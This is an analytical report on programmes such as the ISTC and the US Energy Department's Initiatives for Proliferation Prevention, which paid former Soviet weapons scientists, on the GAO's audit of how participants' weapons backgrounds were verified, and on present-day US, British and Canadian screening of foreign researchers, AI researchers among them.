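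This method, called a regression discontinuity design, avoids much of the problem in the survey. Scientists just above and just below a publication threshold should be similar in ability and ambition, so a sudden difference between them afterwards is likely to come from the grant. Ganguli found that the grants more than doubled the publications of scientists near the threshold and made them more likely to stay in science, with effects that lasted for years. These are large effects for a grant of $500, which was about five months' pay for a mid-level Russian researcher even a few years later.

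However, the entry rule would have excluded many weapons scientists, because their work was secret and they published little in open journals. The study also does not cover the sale of knowledge to other states. It supports one step in the case for the ISTC, that a modest grant can keep a scientist in research when public funding collapses. For a weapons specialist, staying in research could mean working on a civilian project at home, as the funders hoped, or staying at a weapons institute while a foreign grant made up the salary.

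Russian institute leaders later credited the ISTC with helping their institutes survive the 1990s, according to the National Academies. American officials had seen that possibility as a risk, and when reviewing proposals they considered whether a grant might keep open a weapons institute that would otherwise have had to cut back its research.

### Why Russia withdrew

On 11 August 2010, President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree confirming that Russia intended to leave the ISTC. The centre then had 448 projects under way, 342 of them in Russia, according to NTI. The treaty required only six months' notice, but the governing board asked Russia to stay at least until the end of 2014 so that its scientists could complete their projects. Russia agreed to leave slowly, and the Moscow office closed in July 2015.

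By 2010 the original reason for the centre had largely gone. The Russian economy had recovered strongly after 1999 as oil and gas revenues rose, and the state could again pay its scientists. In 2001 the centre's daily rate for a senior scientist was about five times the average Russian wage. According to the ISTC's *Annual Report 2007*, the centre paid $39.6 million that year to 19,916 scientists and team members across all its countries, an average of just under $2,000 each. Russian wages had risen several times over by then, so the grant was usually a welcome supplement to a scientist's income and no longer needed to feed a family.

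Accepting the money was also politically awkward for the Russian government. It wanted others to treat it as an equal, but the centre treated Russian weapons scientists as a danger that foreigners had to pay to contain. The centre's management seems to have recognised the problem. In the 2007 report its new executive director, Adriaan van der Meer, promised to work with all the parties "on an equal footing" and wrote mainly about innovation, jobs and commercial partners. But foreign governments still chose which Russian projects to fund and then inspected them.

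Foreign access had troubled Russian officials from the start. Some ISTC projects at Arzamas-16 used important equipment in classified areas, so the centre's auditors had to go there. The National Research Council reported that Russian staff found visitors from countries without nuclear weapons intrusive and suspected some of looking for weapons secrets. Other critics said the centre let foreigners take Russia's best ideas and scientists. The Defence Ministry's four biological institutes never submitted a proposal, which kept the centre's inspectors out of them. Many officials accepted the intrusion when Russian institutes badly needed money, but it was harder to justify once the state could pay for the work itself.

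The centre's legal position in Russia was also weak. The treaty came into force provisionally in March 1994, but the Russian parliament never ratified it. Medvedev's 2010 decree therefore had to cover both the treaty and the protocol that had applied it temporarily for 16 years. The centre's exemption from taxes and customs duties depended on this arrangement. The exemption pleased the institutes because a dollar from the ISTC bought more than a dollar from a Russian agency, but it also gave a foreign-funded body privileges that Russian funders did not have.

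The same exemption complicated Russia's departure. The centre owned the equipment it bought and had imported much of it duty-free, so transferring it to the institutes could expose them to taxes and paperwork. In December 2012 the board again urged Russia to settle the question for all the equipment at once instead of item by item.

How much each of these motives contributed is uncertain. Money alone does not explain the decision, since Russia could have stayed in the centre as a funder. Russian officials had tolerated the foreign visits and the unratified treaty for years, but the benefits Russia received in return had shrunk. Even before the decree, personal grants had fallen from $39.6 million in 2007 to $25.5 million in 2010, and the number of recipients from nearly 20,000 to just over 11,000.

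The funders saw the centre as more than a way to pay salaries. Ronald Lehman, the American chairman of its board, argued in the 2007 report that close technical cooperation might be essential for spotting new dangers as dual-use technology spread. He thought the centre's greatest contribution to non-proliferation might still lie ahead. A funder with scientists working in a rival's institutes learns who is there, what they can do and whether they are still being paid. This is a serious reason to continue after the emergency has passed, but a suspicious host would dislike the arrangement for the same reason.

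Schweitzer also thought the model worth keeping. His *Containing Russia's Nuclear Firebirds* follows the centre's history to the Russian withdrawal, then devotes a chapter to copying its experience elsewhere while avoiding its pitfalls. Funders' support declined, however. The State Department and its predecessors in the programme had put about $105 million into ISTC projects by March 2001, roughly $15 million a year, but the average over the next 11 years was nearer $10 million. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2013.

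### The centres today

The ISTC moved its headquarters to Nazarbayev University in Astana, and its work changed. In 2018 it funded seven new projects worth $6.1 million, none of them in Russia or Belarus. It paid grants to 929 scientists, compared with nearly 20,000 in 2007. Much of its work was now training in laboratory safety, export controls and the handling of radioactive materials, often funded by the European Union and intended for countries in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia. Its 2026 call for joint research with Japanese partners is part of this broader programme.

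In 1993 the United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine agreed to set up the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, which began funding projects in 1995. The United States provided about 72 per cent of its project funding up to 2000. According to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center*, the centre has allocated more than $470 million to nearly 2,400 projects. It was still active in September 2025, when it trained medical workers in Azerbaijan to respond to chemical, biological and nuclear emergencies.

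That month its board met in Chisinau, Moldova, with American representatives present, and approved $16.2 million in funding for 2025. Its decisions included support for IMPRESS-U, a research programme led by the US National Science Foundation. The US National Academy of Sciences and the Office of Naval Research were paying for it.

Four months later, on 7 January 2026, President Donald Trump ordered American agencies to take immediate steps to withdraw the United States from 66 international organisations. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, lists the Ukrainian centre but not the ISTC. The order declared it contrary to American interests to belong to, participate in or otherwise support the listed organisations, but gave no reason specific to the centre. The State Department described the organisations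 collectively as redundant, mismanaged, wasteful or hostile to American interests.

In 2022 Russia's Defence Ministry had also accused the Ukrainian centre of distributing grants for American biological weapons research, which the centre and Western governments denied. Koblentz (2026), in *U.S. Withdraws from Nonproliferation Center in Ukraine*, calls the allegations unfounded and writes that Russian state media welcomed the American decision. Russia was never a member of the centre, so it had no right to audit results like those it had once received from the ISTC. Such results probably would not have changed what its Defence Ministry said during a war.

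The European Union still funds the Ukrainian centre, but the American decision removes one of its two main donors at a time when the war has displaced many Ukrainian scientists. The ISTC is less exposed for now because Trump's order did not end American membership, although his administration said it was still reviewing international organisations.

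## Checking weapons backgrounds: the audit of a US Energy Department programme

The two science centres also handled payments for the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, a separate programme set up by the US Department of Energy in 1994. It was meant to pay weapons scientists in the former Soviet Union for civilian research and, in the longer term, to help them into permanent jobs in private companies. By 2007 it had spent about $309 million. The department reported that the programme had supplemented the incomes of more than 16,770 people and helped to create 2,790 jobs.

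The programme was for people who had worked on weapons, so the department had to find out what thousands of foreigners had done in secret institutes years earlier. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), an audit released to the public in January 2008, examines how well the department did this.

### Who could take part

American national laboratories prepared the proposals, and an American company normally had to match the department's contribution in money, staff time or equipment. More than 80 per cent of the projects were with Russian institutes. No agreement between governments covered the programme, so the department avoided foreign taxes by sending the money through the ISTC, its Ukrainian sister centre or the US Civilian Research and Development Foundation (CRDF), a tax-exempt American body. These organisations paid the participants directly.

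The department put each participant into one of three categories. Category I was for people who had worked directly on the research, design, production or testing of weapons of mass destruction. Category II was for people with indirect experience, from work on technologies that such weapons could use. Category III was for everyone else. Under the programme's guidance, at least 60 per cent of the people on each project should have had Category I or II experience from before 1991.

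Category II is broad enough that a specialist in heat-resistant alloys might belong in it without ever having seen a weapon. Two honest reviewers could disagree about whether the same person qualifies.

The law appears to have been stricter than the guidance. GAO had criticised the programme in 1999, partly for its poor information on participants' backgrounds. Congress then barred the department from supplementing the income of scientists and engineers who had never worked on weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that deliver them. The ban may not have covered technicians and support staff, but it is hard to reconcile with guidance that let two-fifths of a project's staff have no weapons background.

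### The check on one participant

When a chemist at a Russian institute joins a project, the American laboratory's project manager lists the chemist in the proposal and assigns them a category. To be paid, the chemist must also declare their weapons experience to the paying organisation, using codes for particular kinds of work, such as designing detonators or producing heavy water. The institute's director certifies this self-declaration, and then the ministry that oversees the institute certifies it too.

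The department told GAO that American reviewers examined participants' backgrounds in at least eight stages. The laboratory's project manager did the first review, followed by the representatives and technical committees of a board that coordinated the laboratories, and then by the board's chair. The department did a preliminary review, consulted other agencies and decided whether to approve the project. The paying organisation was then supposed to validate the participants' experience, and the department did another review before work began. Projects lasting more than a year had a ninth review before the department released more money. The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which also audited ISTC projects, did a tenth review for some projects.

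The value of ten reviews depends on whether any reviewer has independent evidence. If all ten rely on the institute's account of the chemist, the tenth reviewer may notice an implausible date of birth but is no more likely than the first to discover an invented career.

### What the auditors counted

GAO examined 207 of the programme's 929 projects. It selected them by criteria such as cost, location and the laboratory in charge, rather than at random, and included all 50 projects that the department counted as commercial successes. GAO then excluded 42 projects on which nobody had yet been paid, 14 that were inactive, and 54 that were too old or lacked reliable records; the department had not collected lists of individual participants before 2000. The remaining 97 projects had paid 6,453 people a total of $25.1 million.

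| Group | People | Share of people | Total pay | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed weapons experience | 2,981 | 46% | $15.0 million | $5,000 |
| Claimed none | 3,472 | 54% | $10.1 million | $2,900 |
| Born in 1970 or later | 972 | 15% | $3.6 million | $3,700 |

The last group overlaps with the other two. The programme looks slightly better when judged by pay than by headcount. Based on GAO's totals, people who claimed weapons experience received on average about 70 per cent more than people who did not, so 60 per cent of the pay went to the group the programme was meant for.

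On 58 of the 97 projects, fewer than 60 per cent of the participants claimed weapons experience, which fell short of the department's own rule. On one $1 million project to develop a particle accelerator, 66 of the 75 people paid claimed no such experience.

Some of these failures probably had little to do with false or missing information, because the laboratories understood the rule differently. Representatives of five laboratories told GAO that they aimed for at least 50 per cent, and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory aimed for 55. The representative of the National Renewable Energy Laboratory did not know of any minimum.

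The participants' ages are harder to dispute than their careers. Someone born in 1970 was 21 when the Soviet Union collapsed and is unlikely to have worked on its weapons. GAO interviewed officials at 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes, and those at 10 of them said the American money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. GAO objected that a programme meant to reduce the danger from Soviet weapons scientists might be helping their institutes train successors.

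The department replied that its rules did not exclude younger people, and that projects sometimes needed their help to produce something a company would buy. Officials at Lawrence Livermore argued that age did not matter, because weapons expertise passes from one generation to the next. A bomb designer's assistant may indeed know something worth buying, but if that is enough to qualify, almost anyone at a weapons institute is eligible and the programme has no natural end.

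The department's count of new jobs was no better supported. It came from an unaudited survey of companies and institutes. One company official had estimated his figure by dividing the firm's spending at the institutes by an average engineer's salary. At a Moscow physics institute that had reported 350 jobs, officials could account for no more than 160, mostly part-time. The department said it later confirmed the original number, but it gave GAO no evidence.

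### People who were never on the list

The largest staffing change that GAO described was on a $1 million project to find new biologically active compounds in Russia. The proposal named 27 people, but 152 eventually received money, so at least 125 of them were not on the list the department had reviewed. GAO found no updated list in the project files and no sign that the department had looked at the additional people.

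A smaller project to develop straw-fired boilers in Ukraine had much the same problem. The department reviewed 18 people, but only five of them were among the 24 whom CRDF paid. Even a perfect investigation of the original team would have covered only about a fifth of the people paid.

The ISTC contract described earlier was meant to prevent this by requiring written consent before an institute replaced a key weapons specialist. On projects paid through CRDF, an institute could change its staff with the American laboratory's approval. CRDF did not report the changes to the department, because it expected the laboratory to do so. On several projects, GAO found no evidence that the department knew about them.

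In another case, an official at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory was confident that a $250,000 project on microorganisms under environmental stress supported former Soviet biological weapons scientists. When GAO visited the institute in July 2007, the Russian project leader said that neither he nor the institute had ever taken part in biological weapons research. The department cancelled the project on 31 July and called a breach of the eligibility rules "an extremely serious matter".

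The project leader's denial was probably true, since it meant giving up money. But it was still only his own word, and a scientist with a secret past might have said the same. The department had no firmer evidence on file, so one conversation was enough to overturn the laboratory's judgement.

### Why the reviewers learned so little

The host state held most of the evidence about scientists' weapons backgrounds. ISTC officials told GAO that the Russian government refused to provide résumés for scientists on projects the centre handled. CRDF officials said that Russia and Ukraine were increasingly resisting the requirement for scientists to declare weapons work. Three officials from the American laboratories said that Russian law made it illegal to ask participants about their backgrounds, so they relied on anecdotes and personal knowledge of the people involved.

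An American physicist who has visited an institute for ten years may have a good idea of who worked on what. The department defended judgements based on such personal knowledge and said it would keep using them. But visitors probably know the senior people they meet but not the other 100 people on the payroll, and another reviewer cannot check a judgement unless someone writes down the reasons for it.

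The reviewers also tended to assume that someone else was checking participants' backgrounds. Senior representatives at five laboratories said they had neither the time nor the means to verify credentials and considered this mainly the department's job. The department usually checked only the key scientists and a few of their colleagues. CRDF had never independently validated anyone's weapons background and did not think its contract required it to. The ISTC relied on the institute's certificate. The Ukrainian centre did a little more, interviewing a sample of participants each year.

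GAO found no written analysis of the participants' weapons backgrounds in any of the project files it examined, although every file contained a formal assessment of export controls and compliance with non-proliferation law. The department could evidently assess a technology from the proposal, but to check a person's career it needed records that Russia would not release.

Even an audit could fail to establish whether participants had weapons experience. In 2005 the Defense Contract Audit Agency reported that 90 per cent of the people on a Pacific Northwest project to detect biological contamination had none. Laboratory officials insisted that the auditors were "just plain wrong" and that the participants were under orders not to discuss their past. GAO then found that the project leader and other scientists had been free to declare weapons experience to CRDF. This weakens the laboratory's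 explanation but does not disprove it, since scientists may tell the organisation paying them things they would not tell a visiting auditor. In 2006 the department, the State Department and the audit agency agreed that questions about weapons work were counterproductive in a financial audit. This may have made the audits run more smoothly, but it also removed one of the few outside checks on participants' backgrounds.

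The layers of approval delayed payments. Scientists at nine of the 22 institutes said they had waited between three months and a year to be paid. Yet on projects paid through the science centres, when a laboratory found a fault in the work, it was usually too late to stop that quarter's payment.

### Whether "did not claim" means "did not have"

GAO's figure of 54 per cent is for people who did not claim weapons experience, some of whom may have had it. CRDF and the ISTC each used more than 20 codes for different kinds of weapons work but had no code for "none". In their records, someone with no weapons experience would therefore have looked the same as someone who chose not to disclose it. Only the Ukrainian centre had a separate code for people who had never been weapons scientists.

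A small amount of concealment would be enough to change the headline finding. If 246 of the 3,472 people who claimed no weapons experience, about 7 per cent, had hidden real weapons work, and nobody had falsely claimed any, the sample would have split evenly. The finding about the 60 per cent rule is more robust, because nearly 900 of them, more than a quarter, would have had to hide relevant experience for the whole sample to reach that level.

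Overclaiming would push the figures the other way. Institutes had a motive to overclaim, because a project with too few weapons scientists might not win approval, and the director who certified the declarations also wanted the grant. Some of the codes made exaggeration easy. For example, a physicist could claim "basic knowledge" of nuclear weapons design, construction and effects without having built a weapon.

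GAO did not document any overclaiming, though the department's checks would have been unlikely to catch careful overclaiming. The results give some reason to think it was limited. Participants were paid whether or not they claimed weapons experience, so an individual already on a project gained little by lying. Institutes that inflated declarations to meet the 60 per cent rule would presumably have inflated them enough to pass, but 58 projects fell short and were paid anyway. The temptation to overclaim was probably greater in the original proposals, before funding was approved.

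The department disputed GAO's conclusion, saying that payment information for all its projects showed that most participants had weapons experience and that they had received most of the money. The claim about the money agrees with GAO's sample. The claim about the people could also be true, because GAO had looked at only 38 per cent of them and had not picked the projects at random. If fewer than about 48 per cent of the remaining 10,300 people lacked weapons experience, most participants overall would have had it. GAO doubted that the department had analysed every payment record in the few weeks it had to comment. The information also came from the same paying organisations that had not verified the declarations, so a larger count would not have made it more reliable.

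### The hearing in Congress

Speakers at a congressional subcommittee hearing on 23 January 2008 described GAO's findings less carefully than GAO had in its audit (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Combating Nuclear Proliferation*, 2008). When one member asked whether half the scientists had no weapons background, GAO's witness replied that they "did not claim any". Another member said that 60 per cent of those audited had not been Soviet-era scientists, apparently mistaking the share of projects that did not meet the rule for a share of people.

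A note left in the department's programme guidance proposed lowering the 60 per cent minimum to 50 per cent "once the current GAO business is over". Adam Scheinman, who represented the department, denied that the note reflected the department's attitude and described 60 per cent as a goal. A 50 per cent rule might have been reasonable, since the State Department used that guideline for its own projects, but GAO's sample, at 46 per cent, would have missed that as well.

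John Dingell, the full committee's chairman, said senior department officials had told his staff that the Russians would "never let us anywhere near anyone they really care about". If they were right, better vetting would have improved the programme's records but not its access to the most dangerous scientists, because Russia decided whom the Americans could meet. Those scientists may also have been the least likely to leave, because the state had the most reason to look after them.

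The department also could not show what the payments had achieved. GAO's witness quoted one of the department's own internal reviews, which had found no hard evidence that the programme had prevented even one scientist from leaving. Scheinman answered that nobody could measure success by the absence of an event. He offered to describe in a closed session institutes that had perhaps worked with the United States instead of with suspect partners. That is a fair defence of an effort to prevent something rare, but it gave Congress no public way to judge whether the money was well spent.

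The subcommittee's chairman, Bart Stupak, then asked whether any institute receiving American money was also working on Iran's nuclear programme. Neither Scheinman nor the State Department's witness knew. Congress had already barred the programme from funding institutes that the Energy Secretary found had been in contact with certain countries about weapons of mass destruction. Work on a civilian reactor, such as the one Russia was supplying to Iran at Bushehr, was an obvious thing to check for, although it would not necessarily have triggered that ban.

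On 25 March the department reported that it had funded projects at institutes that had worked in Iran, and that in some cases it had learned of this work only after the projects ended. It had found no evidence that American money or technology had supported Iranian nuclear projects, and no payments to people at institutes under US economic sanctions. It had suspended projects at institutes involved in Iran's nuclear programmes and cancelled two at another institute of concern. The department's reviewers had been trying to establish what individuals had done before 1991, but it had not kept track of some of their employers' current customers, which should have been easier to find out.

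### Iraq, Libya and a smaller programme

By then the department had extended the programme beyond the former Soviet Union, starting work in Iraq and Libya in 2004 at the State Department's request. It briefed Congress on its plans but did not obtain explicit authority, and GAO thought it should have.

By May 2007 the programme had spent about $2.7 million in Iraq and approved 29 projects there, on subjects such as exposure to radon gas and salt-tolerant wheat. The projects were short because of the violence, and most had no commercial prospects. They could therefore occupy scientists for a while but were unlikely to lead to the private-sector jobs that the programme had promised in Russia.

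Libya had agreed to give up its weapons programmes and said it would keep paying its former weapons scientists itself. The department therefore concentrated on converting facilities, and helped the nuclear research centre at Tajura move into desalination and water chemistry. Of the $934,000 the department had spent on this work by May 2007, about $910,000 went to American laboratories and only $24,000 to work in Libya. Congress had capped the laboratories' share of the programme's funds at 35 per cent after GAO's 1999 review. The department argued that the cap applied to the programme as a whole, but GAO pointed out that the department applied it to each project everywhere else.

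Libya needed technical help more than salaries, so the money was not necessarily wasted. The department also had fewer people to identify in Libya, where it estimated that about 200 scientists had dangerous knowledge. In Russia and the other former Soviet states, it still based its targets on a 1991 estimate of 60,000 people, although it had acknowledged in 2006 that the number had fallen to about 35,000.

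The case for continuing the programme in Russia was weakening for the same reasons that support for the ISTC had weakened there. A senior Russian atomic energy official told GAO in July 2007 that the programme was no longer relevant, because the economy was strong and the scientists were not a danger. Officials at 14 of the 22 institutes said they paid salaries regularly and saw little risk of staff moving to countries of concern. The State Department had begun to "graduate" institutes that could support themselves, yet the Energy Department was funding 35 projects at 17 institutes that had already graduated. Both departments replied that a solvent institute could still employ people with dangerous knowledge.

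The Energy Department accepted eight of GAO's 11 recommendations, including a better documented process for verifying weapons backgrounds, but maintained that it had already reassessed the need for the programme. Annual funding had by then fallen from a peak of $57 million in 2002 to about $30 million. In its March 2008 report to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, the department proposed to wind down, by the end of the 2010 fiscal year, every project that did not involve a high-risk institute. It wanted Russia to share the cost of those that remained. It did not expect to stay in Libya beyond 2011, and planned to be ready for projects in North Korea if the opportunity arose.

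## Screening researchers by their employers, publications and funding

The Energy Department was looking for people who had worked on weapons, but most vetting of foreign researchers now aims to keep out anyone who might pass useful knowledge to a rival's armed forces. Because applicants may hide military work, officials also check records that applicants do not fully control, such as journal articles, patents and university staff pages.

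### Entry to the United States and Britain

The White House's *Proclamation 10043* (2020) suspended the entry of certain Chinese graduate students and researchers, on the grounds that China was acquiring American technology to modernise its military. According to guidance from the University of Massachusetts (2020), the ban applies to people at graduate level or above who want a student or exchange visa and have ever studied at, worked for, done research for or taken money from an organisation that supports "military-civil fusion". This is a Chinese strategy for coordinating companies, universities, research institutes and the armed forces. The immigration law firm Law and Border says the ban covers every field that would contribute to the strategy, including AI.

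The rule has no time limit, so a year at a university it covers counts against an applicant permanently. Applicants may not know which universities it covers. Boston University's *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US* (2021) notes that the State Department had not published its criteria a year after the ban began. By then, American consulates had approved many of Boston University's Chinese students and refused a few.

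China Daily's *Students hit out at US visa refusals* (2021) quotes a refusal form on which an official gave the reason as "attendance at Harbin Institute of Technology". The institute does a great deal of military research, but the official did not mention the student's own work. China Daily also reports Cornell University's complaint that consular officials were applying the rule unevenly. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and Cornell wants to recruit students, so both had an interest in the matter. Even so, officials without published criteria are likely to reach uneven decisions.

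By September 2020 the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation, according to Reuters' *US has canceled more than 1,000 visas for Chinese nationals* (2020). The proclamation's later effect is harder to isolate. The Washington Examiner's *Dramatic decline in visas issued to Chinese and Indian students under Trump* (2026) reports that Chinese applicants received 46 per cent fewer F-1 student visas in the summer of 2025 than in the summer of 2017, but that figure includes undergraduates, whom the proclamation does not cover. The administration had also announced a much wider effort to revoke Chinese students' visas, according to WBHM's *Rubio says U.S. will ‘aggressively’ revoke visas for many Chinese students*.

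Britain screens applicants individually through its Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS). Postgraduates and researchers in sensitive fields need an ATAS certificate before they apply for a visa, unless their nationality is exempt. According to Wikipedia's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme*, the scheme dates from November 2007, and officials look for links to weapons of mass destruction or advanced military technology.

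The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) runs the scheme. A minister said in the parliamentary answer *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (FCDO, 2025) that the scheme had received 33,945 applications between 1 January and 13 November 2025, and that 670 of them, about 2 per cent, had taken more than 30 working days. Times Higher Education's *‘Serious failings’ in UK security checks on researchers* reports an MP's complaint that some scholars had waited as long as six months. Both accounts can be true, since 2 per cent of applicants is still several hundred people. The delays may also fall mainly on a few nationalities, but the FCDO will not release figures by country, citing national security. The Guardian reported in 2023 that refusals had risen from 13 in 2016 to 1,104 in 2022. Part of that increase probably came from the scheme's extension in 2021 to cover researchers as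 well as students.

Britain appears to admit people whom the United States would turn away. The Henry Jackson Society, a London think tank, compared public information about researchers in seven sensitive subjects with an Australian database of Chinese universities' defence links. It found hundreds at British universities who had ties to military-linked institutions, though it did not accuse them of wrongdoing. Matching names to a database cannot show whether British officials missed those ties or examined them and decided that the individuals posed little risk.

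### Research grants in the United States and Canada

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, reviews research proposals for security after choosing them for possible funding. The decision matrix that the Department of War (2026) uses applies to the people essential to a project, such as its principal investigator. Reviewers look back five years and consider four factors:

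- membership of a "malign" foreign talent programme, meaning one that rewards researchers for such things as transferring intellectual property without permission or hiding the arrangement;
- money from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or from certain other foreign entities;
- patents filed abroad before the United States, if American public money paid for the research, or shared with someone at a listed organisation;
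- ties to any organisation on 13 official lists.

Current membership of a malign programme rules out funding. So does a plan to do the research with a listed organisation, although a senior official can waive part of this ban for a university if national security requires it. Past ties require mitigation, which the department decides case by case. For example, it may ask the university to remove someone from the project.

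The department also expects mitigation if a researcher has recently published with someone at a listed organisation, but under the matrix, co-authorship alone should not cause a rejection. Parts of the department have been stricter. According to the University of Rochester's *Federal Agency Risk Reviews of Fundamental Research Projects*, the Army Research Laboratory treats joint papers and even shared conference panels as collaboration. If the partner comes from a "strategic competitor", the laboratory wants an assurance that the relationship has ended or will end.

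One of the 13 lists, known as the 1286 list after a section of a defence law, names 130 academic and research institutions, according to the Department of War. The department's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* includes Fudan University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the University of Science and Technology of China. The only Tsinghua University entry is the Center for International Security and Strategy. The list also includes Moscow's Kurchatov Institute, which once received ISTC grants that the United States helped fund.

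Because the list is published, researchers can check a partner in advance, which they cannot do under the visa rule. The list may still change later, and reviewers use the version that is current when they read the proposal. A researcher who held a visiting post at an unlisted university in 2023 could therefore need mitigation in 2026 if the department had since added the university.

Canada has applied its Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern to federal research grants since May 2024. The government will not fund a project that aims to advance a listed technology, including AI, if anyone working on it under the grant is currently affiliated with a named research organisation or receives money or other support from one. The original list had about 100 organisations in China, Russia and Iran. Screening starts with researchers attesting that they have no such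 ties. Past ties do not count, so a professor can become eligible by resigning an honorary post. The policy also exempts projects that only use an existing technology, such as a study that runs a standard AI model on crop data.

These systems can produce different results for the same person because the governments disagree about how much an old connection reveals. Suppose an engineer took a master's degree at Harbin Institute of Technology in 2019, then completed a doctorate in Toronto and stayed there to work. The proclamation would bar her from an American student or exchange visa. The American grant rules would ignore the degree, because their definition of affiliation excludes students, but they would require mitigation if she had recently published with old classmates still at Harbin. She could work on a Canadian grant, since her own link to Harbin has ended. British officials would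 weigh her history in private.

### What each kind of record can establish

Employment records show who paid a person and when, but they are useful only if officials recognise the employer. The 1286 list identifies the Southwest Computing Center as part of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, but the center's name does not reveal this. An applicant could enter that name honestly and still mislead an official who did not have the list. The official could ask for details, but a rival state may refuse to release them, as Russia did.

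Journal articles show what someone has studied openly, with whom and often with whose money. They are useful because the author cannot easily change them years later. However, many Chinese researchers share the same name once it is written in the Latin alphabet, so a search can attribute someone else's missile research to an applicant. A gap of three years without a paper is also ambiguous, since it might mean secret research, a job in industry or time spent raising children.

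Patents list inventors, owners and filing dates, and can reveal a commercial partner that the applicant did not disclose. They rarely show who uses the invention, and governments can keep military patents secret. Grant records are better evidence of a military connection, because a defence agency presumably saw some value in the work. But defence agencies also fund basic science, and a junior member of a large laboratory may not have chosen the sponsor.

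A specialist can interview applicants to test whether they understand the work they claim to have done. Interviews are better at exposing invented work than concealed work, since a physicist can talk fluently about the civilian part of a job and omit the rest. Applicants may also seem evasive only because they are bound by secrecy. A former supervisor could fill some of the gaps as a referee, but applicants usually choose their own referees, and a referee at a defence institute is answerable to the rival state.

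Screening works best when two records conflict. If an application form lists a civilian post for years when a naval university's website listed the applicant as staff, officials have good evidence that the form is false, but they still do not know what the applicant did at the university.

Employment, publication and funding records cannot reveal classified work that left no public trace. They are also poor evidence of intent, because a scientist with a long record of military work may be trying to leave it behind, while a student with no such record may plan to take the research home. They also cannot predict what a government will ask of someone after admission. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and officials can pressure a researcher through relatives or the promise of a job.

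The Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* announces more annual spot checks, a shared store of past reviews, and automated vetting and continuous monitoring where practicable. These repeated checks could detect a new post in Beijing or a new foreign grant, but not a conversation with a visiting official.

### How often a flag would be right

Even a fairly accurate check produces mostly false alarms if few applicants have done what it is meant to detect. In an invented example, 10,000 researchers apply and 1 per cent of them, or 100, have done relevant weapons work. The check flags 80 of these 100 and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900, or 495 people. Of the 575 people flagged, only 80, or about 14 per cent, have done weapons work.

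Officials can improve that figure by checking a smaller group in which weapons work is more common, for example by selecting certain fields and employers. The table uses the same invented error rates.

| Who is checked | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Weapons workers not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 applicants | 80 | 495 | 14% | 20 |
| 1,000 applicants, including all 100 weapons workers | 80 | 45 | 64% | 20 |
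| 1,000 applicants, including 60 of the weapons workers | 48 | 47 | 51% | 52 |

The middle row is unrealistic because officials would have to know in advance where every weapons worker will be. In the last row, officials choose the group reasonably well and wrongly flag far fewer people, but more than half of the weapons workers get through, most of them unchecked. A rival state could make this worse by moving staff to universities that are not on any published list.

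A second check on the 575 people would also help. With the same error rates, it would leave 64 correct flags and about 25 false ones, so 72 per cent of the flags would be correct. This assumes that the second check uses different evidence from the first, which the Energy Department's many reviews mostly did not do.

The acceptable number of false flags depends on what a flag leads to, since an extra interview takes an afternoon but a refusal may end a career plan. A 5 per cent error rate would mean roughly 1,700 wrongly flagged people in less than a year at the volume of applications Britain received in 2025. The true rates are unknown because a government seldom finds out whether someone it refused was harmless. Even a correct flag concerns only a person's past, and most people who have done weapons work may have no intention of misusing a foreign post.

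### Vetting AI researchers

AI researchers publish a lot, so their affiliations and co-authors are fairly easy to find. It is much harder to tell from a paper whether the work has a military purpose. Research on recognising objects in altered images could help a self-driving car read a defaced road sign or help a missile distinguish a ship from a decoy, and the mathematics may be identical. A reviewer has to look for other clues, such as a defence sponsor, a co-author at a military university or a test set of warship images. But a careful team could publish its results on ordinary photographs and do the military tests in private.

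Open records show an AI researcher's institutional connections more clearly than the purpose of the work, but even the connections can be unclear. The 1286 list includes a defence laboratory for intelligent information processing at Shenzhen University but not the whole university, so it does not cover researchers in other departments. Its entry for the Chinese Academy of Sciences is less precise, covering the academy "and select affiliates". These include the Institute of Computing Technology, but the entry does not mention the Institute of Automation in Beijing, a major centre for AI. A foreign partner would have to ask whether the academy's own listing covers that institute.

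Researchers in industry are even harder to check. Companies do much of the most advanced AI research and publish only part of it. An engineer's public record may stop when their most relevant work begins, and a screener could not tell from the gap alone whether the reason was ordinary commercial secrecy or a defence contract.

Defence funding is a weak guide to what an individual researcher does. If China copied the American grant rules and treated recent money from a rival's military as a warning sign, it would flag every American academic with a Department of War grant, including those working on pure theory. Most of them have probably never worked on a weapon. Screeners should be equally careful not to assume that a Chinese computer scientist does weapons work because their university has defence contracts.

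Some transfers involve nobody a government could have vetted. In 2024 it emerged that researchers, including some at the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Llama for military intelligence work. Because the American company Meta had released the model openly, they needed no visa, grant or foreign collaborator to use it.

### Evidence of harm and benefit

In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to charges against academics. MIT Technology Review reported in December 2021 that about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted and that nearly 90 per cent were of Chinese heritage. Many cases were unfinished and some defendants were abroad, so those not convicted had not all been cleared by the courts.

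The academic cases under the US Justice Department's China Initiative mostly concerned undisclosed ties to China rather than stolen technology. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2022. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his Chinese funding and of tax offences. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. The official in charge said it had created a harmful perception of bias, though he had not found that prejudice drove the prosecutions.

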